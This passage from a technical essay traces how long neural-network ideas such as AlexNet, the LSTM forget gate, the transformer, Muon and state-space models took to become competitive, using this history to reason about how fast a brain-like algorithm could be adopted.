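Accuracy is harder to judge. AlexNet's developers measured the effect of two smaller novelties. Scaling each unit's output by its neighbours' lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 points, and overlapping pooling regions lowered it by 0.3. Together, these gains amount to less than a fifth of the network's eight-point lead. The developers gave no figure for dropout. Without it, the network might have lost much more accuracy, or might have had to be smaller.

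Results on CIFAR-10 allow a closer comparison. In 2012 Cireşan's networks, with S-shaped units and no dropout, averaged 15.9% error when trained on the unprocessed photographs, beating the previous record of 18.5%. A committee of eight of Cireşan's networks reached 11.2%. AlexNet's developers reported 11% for a single four-layer network of the new type, so the older methods needed about eight networks to match one with the newer methods.

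A 1998-style network would probably have won in 2012, though by a smaller margin and after much longer training. This suggests that a lack of hardware and data was the main cause of the delay, while new methods accounted for a good part of the winning margin. ImageNet appeared in 2009, and in January 2011 Cireşan and colleagues described the type of graphics card that AlexNet used as the latest generation. AlexNet won less than two years later, which also suggests that the ideas took little time to work once the data and hardware existed.

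Attitudes probably added to the delay. AlexNet's developers recall that around 2012 a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group on the grounds that it used a neural network and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most researchers in the field expected to design such systems by hand. After AlexNet they switched to deep networks within a year or two, and by 2015 the error had fallen to a third of AlexNet's.

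Large data centres already exist, so a brain-like algorithm is more likely to have to wait for data than for computing power. If it needs a kind of training experience that nobody has collected, someone would first have to collect it, as Li's team did for photographs.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The vision transformer, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and his colleagues published in 2021, cuts an image into patches and lets each patch draw on all the others from the first layer. It has to learn from data that neighbouring pixels belong together, because this isn't built into its design. According to *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025), convolutional networks do better when training starts from scratch or when the data for initial training are limited, while vision transformers commonly do better when there are enough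 data. Karpathy likewise found that a vision transformer shrunk to the size of the 1989 network could not match it.

By 2026, transformers had increasingly replaced convolutional networks for most vision tasks, sometimes in hybrids of the two, according to *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026). Pretraining on a large, general collection of images has also weakened convolutional networks' advantage on small datasets. *SpiderNets* (2025) trained both kinds of network on only a few hundred labelled images to predict how much fear a picture causes. The pretrained transformers made better use of the small dataset, although a modern convolutional network, ConvNeXtV2, was one of the two models with the lowest projected error.

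Hubel and Wiesel's work on the brain inspired convolutional networks, but the newer vision transformers seem to match brain activity about as well. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Colin Conwell and colleagues, who found this for the part of the human visual system that recognises objects when both kinds of model were trained the same way. The training objective and the choice of images mattered more than the architecture.

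## LSTM: one missing part, then a search that found little to improve

Long short-term memory (LSTM) is a recurrent network built to avoid vanishing gradients. For several years before 2017 it was the usual choice for speech and text. Its first version lacked a part it needed to handle continuous streams of data. Two groups later ran very large experiments to test whether changes would improve the finished design. We can therefore use LSTM to compare finding a missing component with tuning a method that already works.

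### How the cell works

An ordinary recurrent network multiplies the error signal by a weight and the slope of a unit's activation function at each step back through time. In *Long Short-Term Memory*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) showed that a single unit connected to itself passes this signal back unchanged when the slope times the weight of the self-connection equals 1. The simplest solution is a linear unit with a slope of 1 and a self-connection weight fixed at 1, which keeps its value from one step to the next.

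Such a unit works by itself only on simple problems. If it has to store the first symbol of a sequence and ignore the next hundred, its input weight should be large for the first symbol and close to zero for the others, so training pushes the weight in both directions. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber solved this with gates, which are extra units whose output between 0 and 1 multiplies a signal entering or leaving the cell.

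The table gives the version that later became standard. The input at time t is x_t, the network's previous output is y_{t−1}, W and R are weights, and b is a learned constant called a bias. The function σ is the S-curve, and tanh is a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1.

| Quantity | Formula | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | z_t = tanh(W_z x_t + R_z y_{t−1} + b_z) | New information |
| Input gate | i_t = σ(W_i x_t + R_i y_{t−1} + b_i) | How much of the candidate to write |
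| Forget gate | f_t = σ(W_f x_t + R_f y_{t−1} + b_f) | How much of the old content to keep |
| Cell state | c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t z_t | The memory itself |
| Output gate | o_t = σ(W_o x_t + R_o y_{t−1} + b_o) | How much of the memory to pass on |
| Output | y_t = o_t tanh(c_t) | What other units receive |

Suppose the cell state starts at 0, and the first symbol gives a candidate value of 0.8 with the input gate at 1. The cell state becomes 0.8. If the input gate then stays at 0 and the forget gate at 1 for a hundred steps, the state is still 0.8. While the output gate is at 0, the other units receive nothing from the cell. When it opens to 1, they receive tanh(0.8), or about 0.66.

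By the same formula, with the gates held fixed, a small change in c_{t−1} changes c_t by f_t times as much. Over a hundred steps the gradient is multiplied by a hundred forget-gate values, which leaves it intact if they are all 1. Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, point out that the LSTM can't represent anything an ordinary recurrent network couldn't, so its only advantage is that gradient descent can train it.

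### The missing forget gate

The 1997 cell had no forget gate. Its state followed c_t = c_{t−1} + i_t z_t, so the gradient factor was exactly 1 and the cell could add to its memory but never clear it.

This did not matter in the original experiments, which used artificial sequences. The LSTM bridged a gap of 100 steps in every trial of a task where standard gradient methods had failed at 10, after an average of 5,040 training sequences. On a harder task it bridged 1,000 steps filled with random distracting symbols. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had designed hard tasks because they had found that guessing weights at random solved many of the field's existing test problems faster than the published algorithms did.

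However, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reset the network's activations to zero after every sequence, and a real stream of speech or text has no such resets. If each step adds 0.1 to the state, it reaches 10 after a hundred steps. There tanh is almost flat, with a slope below one hundred-millionth, so the cell's output sticks at 1 and almost no error signal gets back in. They knew that the state could drift and started the input gate nearly closed to limit this early in training, but that doesn't help with a stream that never ends.

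In *Learning to Forget*, Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) ran the benchmark tasks as continuous streams. Every algorithm failed, including the LSTM, but adding a forget gate let the LSTM solve them easily. One of the tasks was the embedded Reber grammar, in which the network reads strings of letters generated by fixed rules and has to remember the second letter to predict the second-last. When the strings came separately, the 1997 LSTM had failed in only 2 of 150 trials.

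Felix Gers and his colleagues first described the gate in a 1999 technical report, two years after the journal paper on the LSTM. They had to run the method under conditions its inventors had not tested, but they didn't have to wait for faster computers, since the 1997 networks for the Reber grammar had fewer than 300 weights.

### From artificial tasks to products

Even after the LSTM cell was finished, no competitive system used it for several years. One obstacle was that the usual training method needed a correct answer at every time step, but nobody marks where each letter begins in a line of handwriting or each sound in a recording. In 2006 Alex Graves, then a student of Schmidhuber's, and his colleagues removed this requirement with connectionist temporal classification (CTC). At every step the network gives a probability to each character and to a blank. Merging repeated characters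 and then deleting the blanks gives the text, so "cc–a–tt" becomes "cat". Training raises the total probability of all step-by-step labellings that reduce to the right text.

If a recording has two steps and its correct text is "a", the network might give "a" a probability of 0.6 at the first step and 0.5 at the second, with the rest going to the blank. Three labellings reduce to "a": "aa" with probability 0.3, "a–" with 0.3 and "–a" with 0.2. Training pushes their total of 0.8 towards 1, and nobody has to mark the step where the "a" occurred. On the TIMIT speech test, an LSTM with CTC beat a conventional statistical recogniser that Graves and his colleagues had built as a baseline.

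Graves's LSTM networks won handwriting recognition contests in 2009. In a talk for Serious Science, Schmidhuber attributes these wins to cheap computing, which by his rule of thumb cost about 250 times less in 2009 than in 1997. But CTC, the training method, was only three years old, and a faster computer in 2005 would not have supplied it. The contest results therefore don't show how much of the success came from the hardware and how much from the training method.

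Larger results followed quickly. In 2013 Graves, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and Hinton built a network of several stacked LSTM layers that got 17.7% of the speech sounds in TIMIT wrong, compared with 23.0% for the pretrained network of 2009. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le used LSTMs to translate English into French and scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 33.3 for a conventional phrase-based system. Google adopted LSTMs for speech recognition in 2015 and for translation in 2016, when its engineers reported 60% fewer translation errors on average than with their previous system.

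The LSTM took 12 years to become competitive, counting from the 1997 paper, or 14 counting from a 1995 technical report. The missing part was in place by 2000 and the cell was nearly complete, so most of that time came afterward.

### Two searches for a better cell

By 2015 the LSTM was successful enough that people wondered whether its design was good, since it looked arbitrary. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had written that they chose their network layouts "quite arbitrarily".

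In *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) compared the standard LSTM cell with eight variants, each with one change. They used three tasks: classifying speech sounds in TIMIT, transcribing handwriting from pen movements, and predicting the next notes in Bach chorales. For each of the 27 combinations of cell and task, they trained 200 networks with randomly chosen hyperparameters, 5,400 in all. A run took about a day on average, so the study used almost 15 years of processor time, or about six weeks on their 128 processors.

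They then compared the best tenth of the runs for each variant:

- Removing the forget gate, or the tanh on the output, made results significantly worse on all three tasks.
- Removing the input gate, the output gate or the tanh on the candidate hurt speech and handwriting but not music.
- Removing the peepholes, which are extra connections from the cell to its gates, made no significant difference. Neither did tying the forget gate to the input gate, so that the cell discards exactly as much as it writes.
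- Adding connections between all the gates, as in the 1997 design, did not help on any task and hurt on music.

No variant was significantly better than the standard cell, and the hyperparameters mattered far more than these changes to the cell. The learning rate alone accounted for more than two thirds of the variation in test results on every task, followed by network size. These shares depend on the ranges searched, which spanned a factor of 10,000 for the learning rate and ten for layer size. The learning rate was still easy to tune because good values spanned up to a factor of 100. The best region also didn't shift with network size, so a researcher can find a learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one.

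Schmidhuber was one of the co-authors, so the team had some interest in the result. Jozefowicz and colleagues, mostly at Google, were trying to beat the LSTM. Their program kept a list of the 100 best cells found so far, starting with the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler two-gate cell from 2014. It repeatedly altered a cell from the list by swapping, inserting or removing operations. A new cell first had to read five symbols and reproduce them in order. Of 10,000 cells, about 1,000 passed, and the program tested these on up to three tasks with an average of 220 hyperparameter settings each.

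The table shows results for two of the tasks and a later test on language. The arithmetic task was to add or subtract numbers hidden among irrelevant letters. The XML task was to predict the next character in a file of nested tags. The language test used the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of about a million words, and was scored by perplexity. A perplexity of 80 means the network is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely words, so lower is better.

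| Cell | Arithmetic accuracy | XML accuracy | Perplexity on language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent network | 29.5% | 32.1% | 97.7 |
| LSTM without forget gate | 29.3% | 23.4% | 100.8 |
| LSTM | 89.2% | 42.5% | 81.4 |
| LSTM, forget-gate bias of 1 | 90.2% | 44.4% | 79.8 |
| GRU | 89.6% | 46.0% | 91.7 |
| Best new cell on arithmetic and XML | 92.1% | 47.5% | 94.6 |

Some of the cells the search found did somewhat better on some tasks, but none consistently beat the LSTM and the GRU. The three best were all similar to the GRU. Jozefowicz and colleagues acknowledge that a longer search would have found more varied designs, so their result applies to cells close to those already known.

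The most useful change was to start the forget gate with a positive bias. With small random weights and no bias, the gate starts at about 0.5, so the gradient halves at every step and falls to a millionth of its size after 20 steps. A starting bias of 1 puts the gate at 0.73, which leaves about 0.002 of the gradient after 20 steps, and a bias of 2 leaves about 0.08. Gers and colleagues recommended this change in 2000. Fifteen years later, Jozefowicz and colleagues found that many practitioners had never heard of it, and warned that someone who left it out might wrongly conclude that LSTMs cannot learn long-range patterns. This was a smaller version of the delay that bad starting weights caused in deep networks, and it continued after the fix was published.

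### Comparisons with untuned baselines

Other researchers kept publishing cells that appeared to beat the LSTM on language. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, suspected that the inventors had tuned their own networks more carefully than the LSTM. They compared the LSTM with two of its strongest rivals, the recurrent highway network and a cell that Google's automated architecture search had selected from thousands of candidates. They gave all three the same number of weights and tuned them with the same program, which adjusted the learning rate, the share of weights used to represent words, and several settings that prevent overfitting.

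The table gives perplexities. The first column has the best published results in the paper's comparison from before this round of tuning, with the number of weights in brackets. The other two columns are for networks with 24 million weights.

| Design | Penn Treebank, published | Penn Treebank, retuned | Wikitext-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million) | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 | 75.6 |
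| Cell from automated search | 62.4 (54 million) | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The ranking reversed, with the LSTM going from worst of the three to best, because it gained almost 11 points while each rival gained about 3. Melis and colleagues estimated that a gap of 1 point is larger than chance would produce, so the LSTM's lead over the automated cell on the Penn Treebank is real but small. On a third dataset, which tests how well models predict single characters, the three designs were nearly equal.

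They could not rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the highway network had already received more tuning in its original paper. A separate team led by Stephen Merity, working at the same time, also beat the published rivals with a tuned LSTM, scoring 57.3, which makes it less likely that the result came from a quirk of one setup.

Settings also did not carry over between datasets. A one-layer LSTM with the best settings for the Penn Treebank scored 76.3 on Wikitext-2, which is about twice as large. Tuning on Wikitext-2 lowered the score to 65.9. This improvement of 10.4 points is larger than the gap between the best and worst designs in the table.

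Tuning one four-layer network this way took about 1,500 training runs, and a simple grid of five values for each of six settings would have taken 15,625. (Melis and colleagues give nearly 8,000, apparently because they calculated 6⁵ instead of 5⁶.) Few inventors of a new cell would tune the method they hoped to replace this thoroughly.

Unequal tuning can make an idea's measured maturation time too short or too long. Dating the highway network's success to 2016 would have been premature, because the system seemed competitive then but was not on a fairer test a year later. A new method given a few dozen training runs can also lose to an old one that has had thousands, even though it might win with equal tuning. A brain-like algorithm would probably face this second problem when researchers compare it with language models.

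### Finding a part and refining a method

Adding the forget gate raised accuracy on the arithmetic task from 29% to 89%. A small group came up with the gate after seeing the method fail and working out what the cell could not do. A program later searched over 10,000 cells, testing 230,000 configurations, and the improvements it found raised accuracy by another three points.

Money speeds up refinement more than it speeds up the search for a missing part. Refinement consists of many independent training runs, so an organisation with a large data centre can do years of it in weeks. Finding a missing part is harder to schedule, because someone first has to notice that it is missing. The 1997 LSTM passed nearly every test its inventors set, despite its missing part. A brain-like algorithm could likewise succeed on toy problems, then fail on a continuous stream of experience for a reason that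 no hyperparameter tuning would fix.

Automated search might find such parts too. Neither study tested this, since both started from cells that already had a forget gate. They also covered only recurrent cells, and the next big improvement came in 2017 from the transformer, which dropped recurrence.

The two kinds of work are also harder to separate than the arithmetic example suggests. The forget-gate bias is a single number, so setting it looks like refinement, but it can determine whether an LSTM learns a long-range task at all. And the refinements of Melis and colleagues were large enough to overturn published rankings. The LSTM's history does support the narrower claim that its cell was close to the best of its type by 2000. This fits Byrnes's expectation that a field gets near its ceiling soon after it has the right idea, although in this case another nine years passed before the first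 contest wins.

### Recurrent networks after the transformer

Transformers have displaced LSTMs in large language models, but recurrent networks are still being used and developed. The best-known successor to the LSTM is *xLSTM* (2024), from a team led by Hochreiter. It addresses three weaknesses of the LSTM cell that *Benchmarking Transformer and xLSTM for Time-Series Forecasting of Heat Consumption* (2026) lists: the cell cannot revise what it has stored, its memory is small, and it does not compute in parallel.

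The extended version has two kinds of cell. The first, sLSTM, uses an exponential function for its input gate, so the gate can take values far above 1, and divides the cell's content by a running total of the gate values. If the total so far is 1 and a new input arrives with a gate of e³, or about 20, the new input makes up 95% of the memory. One important input can therefore replace almost everything stored earlier. The second, mLSTM, stores a grid of numbers instead of the old cell's single number. It writes each item as a key and a value, and finds the value again by comparing a query with the keys. Its gates do not depend on the previous output, so the hardware can process all the steps of a training sequence at once.

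In the developers' own tests, a version made only of mLSTM cells did slightly better than its rivals on some kinds of text. On pages from the music magazine NME, its perplexity was 13.12, against 13.28 for Mamba, a state-space model, and 14.12 for Llama, a transformer. Melis and colleagues found that gaps like these between a new design and its inventors' baselines could disappear with equal tuning.

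Much of the later work applies the new cells to sequences other than ordinary text. *xLSTMTime* (2024) adapts them to long-term forecasting, and *GatedxLSTM* (2025) uses them to recognise emotions in conversation and describes other versions for DNA, proteins and facial expressions. The 2026 heat-consumption study uses both kinds of cell with only small changes, such as extra layers to match the size of its data.

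## Transformers: an idea that fitted existing hardware and software

A transformer processes all the words of a text at once, while an LSTM reads them one after another. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the design in June 2017. The same paper reported better translations than any LSTM system had produced, so the design's maturation time, counted from publication, was zero. This was partly because of the design itself and partly because other people had only recently finished most of the components it needed.

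### Attention in translation

The neural translators of 2014 used one recurrent network to compress the source sentence into a list of numbers, and another to write the translation from that list. The list was the same length for every sentence, so quality dropped sharply on long ones. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate list for every source word instead. Before writing each word of the translation, their network used a mechanism called attention, which scored all the source words for relevance, turned the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averaged the lists using those weights.

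After about five days of training, adding attention raised the BLEU score for English to French from 17.8 to 26.8. Moses, a conventional phrase-based system, scored 33.3, but the networks' vocabulary was limited to 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, an attention network trained for longer scored 36.2, against 35.6 for Moses, which was also trained on 418 million words of extra text. Attention was therefore competitive on part of the task from the start, although a recurrent network still processed the words one at a time.

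### Inside the transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent network and kept the attention. Each token, which is a word or a piece of one, starts as a list of 512 numbers. The network multiplies this list by learned weights to produce three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. Comparing one token's query with another's key shows how relevant the second token is to the first, and the value is the information that the second token passes on. For all tokens together, the calculation is

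Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V,

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of a key. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

Suppose the text is "the dog barked", each key has four numbers, and the query for "barked" is (2, 0, 2, 0). To keep the example short, each value is a single number.

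| Token | Key | Score (query × key) | Score ÷ √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| dog | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 10 |
| barked | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 2 |

The output for "barked" is the weighted average of the values, about 7.1, and most of it comes from "dog".

Dividing by √d_k prevents another case of vanishing gradients. The keys in the 2017 model had 64 numbers, and the score of a random query and key of that length is typically about 8 in size. A gap of 8 between two scores gives one token about 3,000 times the weight of the other, and at such extremes the softmax is almost flat, so hardly any error signal gets through. Dividing by 8 reduces the gap to 1 and the ratio to about 2.7.

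The rest of a transformer block is simple:

1. Eight attention calculations, or heads, run side by side with their own weights, and the block joins their outputs. With a single head the BLEU score was 0.9 points lower.
2. A small network with 2,048 rectified linear units then processes each token separately.
3. Around both of these steps, the block adds the input x to the step's output and rescales the sum: LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)).

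Six blocks process the source sentence and six generate the translation. Attention by itself does not account for word order, so the network adds sine and cosine values to each token's embedding to mark its position.

### Why it trains in parallel

In an LSTM, every gate at step t needs the output of step t − 1. A sentence of 50 tokens therefore takes 50 steps in sequence, even on a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once. A transformer layer can process all 50 tokens at once. One matrix multiplication gives all 2,500 scores between the tokens, and another gives the weighted averages.

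The network sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of 0, so the part that writes the translation can't use them to predict earlier ones. During training the correct translation is known, so the network can predict all its tokens at the same time. When translating new text, it still has to write one token after another.

Attention also gives the error signal a shorter path. In a recurrent layer, the signal from the last of 50 tokens passes through 49 steps to reach the first, whereas attention connects them directly. However, the number of attention scores grows with the square of the text's length. By the paper's formulas, an attention layer that represents each token as a list of 512 numbers needs about a tenth as much computation as a recurrent layer for 50 tokens, the same amount for 512 tokens, and more for longer texts. State-space models, the subject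 of the next section, aim to address this weakness.

### Results at publication

The table gives BLEU scores on a standard test and the estimated computation for training on English-to-German translation. An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks.

| System | English–German | English–French | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM translator | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
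| The same, as an ensemble | 26.3 | 41.2 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Convolutional translator (ConvS2S) | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| The same, as an ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base size | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base model trained for 12 hours on a machine with eight graphics cards, and the big model for three and a half days. The paper gives its French translation score as 41.8 in the abstract and results table but 41.0 in the text. Both scores beat every earlier single network, but only the higher one beats the best earlier ensemble.

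A maturation time of zero leaves out the work before publication. In a footnote, Vaswani and colleagues credit one author with having "tuned and evaluated countless model variants" and two others with long days of work on a new code library that greatly improved the results. They do not say how long this took. The maturation time is just under three years if counted from the first use of attention in translation, which is still short compared with backpropagation or the LSTM.

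### What was already in place

Almost everything else in the transformer came from earlier work, much of it only a year or two old.

| Component | Published | What it does in the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of translated sentences | 2014 | Supply 4.5 million English–German and 36 million English–French pairs |
| Adam | 2015 | Sets the size of each weight's update |
| Residual connections | 2016 | Add each step's input to its output |
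| Layer normalisation | 2016 | Keeps the numbers for each token in a steady range |

Residual connections, like the LSTM's memory cell, keep the error signal from vanishing. If each of ten layers multiplies the signal by 0.1, a ten-billionth of it survives. If each layer also passes its input straight through, the factor per layer becomes 1.1, and the signal arrives at 2.6 times its original size. Layer normalisation works like batch normalisation, but it computes the mean and variance over a single token's values instead of over a batch of examples.

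Adam adapts the step to the usual size of each weight's gradient, so a weight with a gradient of 0.001 moves about as far as one with a gradient of 1. Adam may have been essential for training transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained by plain gradient descent in batches of more than 128, although Srećković and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, came close to Adam's results without it by using the right hyperparameters. Someone who tried a transformer in 2010, without Adam, might have concluded that it could not learn.

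Hardware and software were ready too. In 2015 Google had released TensorFlow, which computed the backward pass automatically. NVIDIA's graphics cards and Google's own neural network chips, called TPUs, were both built to multiply matrices quickly. The new code library came out with the paper, and a Google team used the library's transformer in BERT, a 2018 language model.

### The hardware lottery

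The transformer may have won because of this fit rather than because it was the better idea. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. Her main example is deep learning, which she thinks ordinary processors held back for decades because they do one thing at a time and move data through a narrow channel. Software can have the same effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly worked in Lisp and Prolog, which suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write.

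She doesn't discuss the transformer, but the 2017 paper contains good evidence for her view. Bahdanau and colleagues had computed relevance scores with a small neural network. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied queries by keys instead, because fast code for matrix multiplication already existed. The multiplied scores worked worse for long keys, so they divided by √d_k to repair the version that suited the hardware. They shaped the idea to fit the machines, so their success wasn't just luck.

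Capsule networks, which also appeared in 2017, fitted existing hardware less well than transformers did. They aimed to fix convolutional networks' trouble with rotated objects, and they use unusual operations. Hooker reports, citing work by Paul Barham and Michael Isard, that these operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips and TPUs. No one can say whether capsule networks would have succeeded on other hardware, and Hooker admits that such counterfactuals are hard to test.

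But fit with the hardware can't be the whole explanation for the transformer's success. The convolutional translator in the table also processed all positions at once, and the base transformer beat it on German with about a third of the computation. The computation figures are less fair to the LSTM, because Vaswani and colleagues calculated them by multiplying training time by an estimate of the speed each card could sustain. If a network leaves most of the chip idle, this method counts computation that the chip never did.

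How soon a brain-like algorithm could become a working system depends largely on whether someone can express it as large matrix multiplications. Hooker notes that brains seem to learn through local updates, without backpropagation's pass through the whole network. She estimates that a new generation of chips typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. If the algorithm needed its own chip, that delay would come on top of any time spent tuning it.

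### Three years to GPT-3

The transformer's success in translation was immediate, but its best-known use, the general-purpose language model, took another three years.

| Date | System | Weights | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Transformer (big) | 213 million | Translation without recurrence |
| 2018 | GPT (OpenAI) | about 100 million | Learns to predict the next token, then retrains briefly for each task |
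| October 2018 | BERT (Google) | 340 million | Fills in missing tokens, using the text on both sides |
| 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 1.5 billion | Attempts some tasks without retraining |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | Learns tasks from a few examples in its input |

The architecture hardly changed over this period. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes its network as almost identical to the 2017 original. BERT averaged 82.1 on a set of language understanding tests, compared with 75.1 for GPT and 71.0 for an LSTM system with attention. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents GPT-3 as a fairly straightforward enlargement of GPT-2. The online essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* calls GPT-3's design an obsolete one from early 2018, which OpenAI kept mainly because its software for that design already worked.

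Training computation grew far more than the design changed. According to the same essay, training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 14,000 times as much as the big translation model. The 2017 machine would have needed about 130 years to do it. The training text grew from 40 gigabytes for GPT-2 to 570 for GPT-3, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). Hooker cites an estimate of more than $12 million for the training run, so someone also had to believe it was worth the money, though many researchers expected larger models to bring diminishing returns. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, even the announcement of GPT-3 drew remarkably little interest.

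A successor to the transformer would not have to repeat most of this wait. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (July 2026) reported comparisons of training methods at up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a sixth of the total used to train GPT-3. A training run that set a record in 2020 is now close in scale to an ordinary experiment at a large company.

### When the lead over the LSTM became visible

The 2017 results showed that the transformer was better, but not by how much. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers with equal numbers of weights, trained on the same web text in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage just as well, but fell behind on later tokens, where there is more earlier text to draw on. The transformer's full advantage was therefore probably hard to see in translation,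 where most sentences are far shorter than these passages.

This comparison left out the amount of computation, which Gundlach and colleagues measured directly. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, and it has a floor because no model can predict text perfectly. The part above the floor falls as a power of the training computation C. Suppose it starts at the same value for two methods, then falls as C^−0.09 for one and as C^−0.075 for the other. The better method then needs only C^(0.075/0.09), or about C^0.83, to match the loss the other reaches with C. It therefore uses less computation by a factor of about C^0.17, which grows tenfold when C grows a millionfold.

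Their measurements followed this pattern:

- At a loss that a modern transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, less than two minutes' work for one of the 2017 cards, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation.
- At a lower loss it needed 29 times as much.
- At the scale of the largest models of 2017, they estimate a factor of about 77.
- At the scale of 2023, they extrapolate a factor of 352, in this case for a transformer without the later improvements.

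The largest LSTM in these experiments had 20.5 million weights, so the last figure is a very long extrapolation, and small errors in the exponents would change it a lot. Gundlach and colleagues also found little published work on scaling up LSTMs. As with the comparisons by Melis and colleagues, better tuning of the older method might shrink the gap.

Even so, a small test would have shown which algorithm was better but understated its lead. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some future algorithm could do worse than its rivals at small scale but better at large scale, and people would probably discard it. If a brain-like algorithm behaves this way, small demonstrations will make it look less important than it is, leaving as little warning as Byrnes expects.

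### Two changes that spread within months

Skarupke observes in *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better* that the code of a current open model still looks very similar to the 2017 design, although almost every detail has changed. Two of the larger changes to training show how fast an improvement can now spread.

Keller Jordan and his colleagues described Muon, an optimiser that replaces Adam, in a 2024 blog post. Adam treats each weight separately, while Muon treats a layer's weights as one matrix and evens out the update. If the update would move the matrix by 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon moves it equally far in both. In February 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that it had used Muon to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, on 5.7 trillion tokens. According to *MuonAll* (2025), the company adapted Muon by adding weight decay, which pulls weights slightly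 towards zero, and rescaling the updates.

In April, *Dion* (2025) doubted whether Muon would suit a model with 405 billion weights, because the existing software repeated part of the calculation on many chips. By July, Moonshot had used a modified Muon to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. Muon had gone from a blog post to one of the largest open models in less than a year. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* later found that Muon matched or beat Adam with weight decay on two large models, although Adam worked better for one kind of weight.

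Reasoning training spread faster still. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before answering. During this training, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and each success makes the steps that led to it more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a similar model, along with a description of its method.

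DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. If one attempt in four is correct, the average score is 0.25, so training reinforces the correct attempt by 0.75 and discourages the others by 0.25 each, before a final rescaling. Skarupke, who says he knows little about reinforcement learning, considers this only a modest improvement on PPO, an algorithm from 2017. He thinks o1 mattered because it proved that the approach worked, after which others found many ways to do it.

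The four months between o1 and R1 show how long it took to copy a success. OpenAI had not published how long its own work took. Both changes left the chips, the data and most of the software unchanged, so a laboratory could add them to its existing system. A brain-like algorithm that replaced backpropagation would probably take longer to copy, but rivals who knew it worked would avoid much of the search.

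## State-space models: starting weights, custom code and an established rival

State-space models are a bigger change than Muon or reasoning training because they are meant to replace attention, the central part of the transformer. They summarise everything read so far in a memory of fixed size, so the computation they need grows in proportion to the length of a text, while attention's grows with the square of the length. Getting them to work took a special starting matrix and code written for particular chips, and they still had to compete with attention, which thousands of people were improving.

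### From an equation to a program

The idea comes from control theory. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, trace it to Rudolf Kalman's work of 1960. A system has a hidden state x, which changes over time in response to an input u and produces an output y:

x′(t) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), y(t) = Cx(t).

Here x′(t) is the rate at which the state changes. In a leaking water tank, x is the water level, u is the flow from the tap, and A is negative because a fuller tank drains faster.

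A computer receives its inputs one at a time, so it needs a version that moves in steps of some size Δ. A standard approximation gives

x_k = Āx_{k−1} + B̄u_k, with Ā = (1 + ΔA/2)/(1 − ΔA/2) and B̄ = ΔB/(1 − ΔA/2).

If A = −1, B = C = 1 and Δ = 0.1, then Ā is about 0.905 and B̄ about 0.095. An input of 1 followed by zeros produces the states 0.095, 0.086, 0.078 and so on. When the state has many numbers, A becomes a matrix, and the division becomes a matrix inversion.

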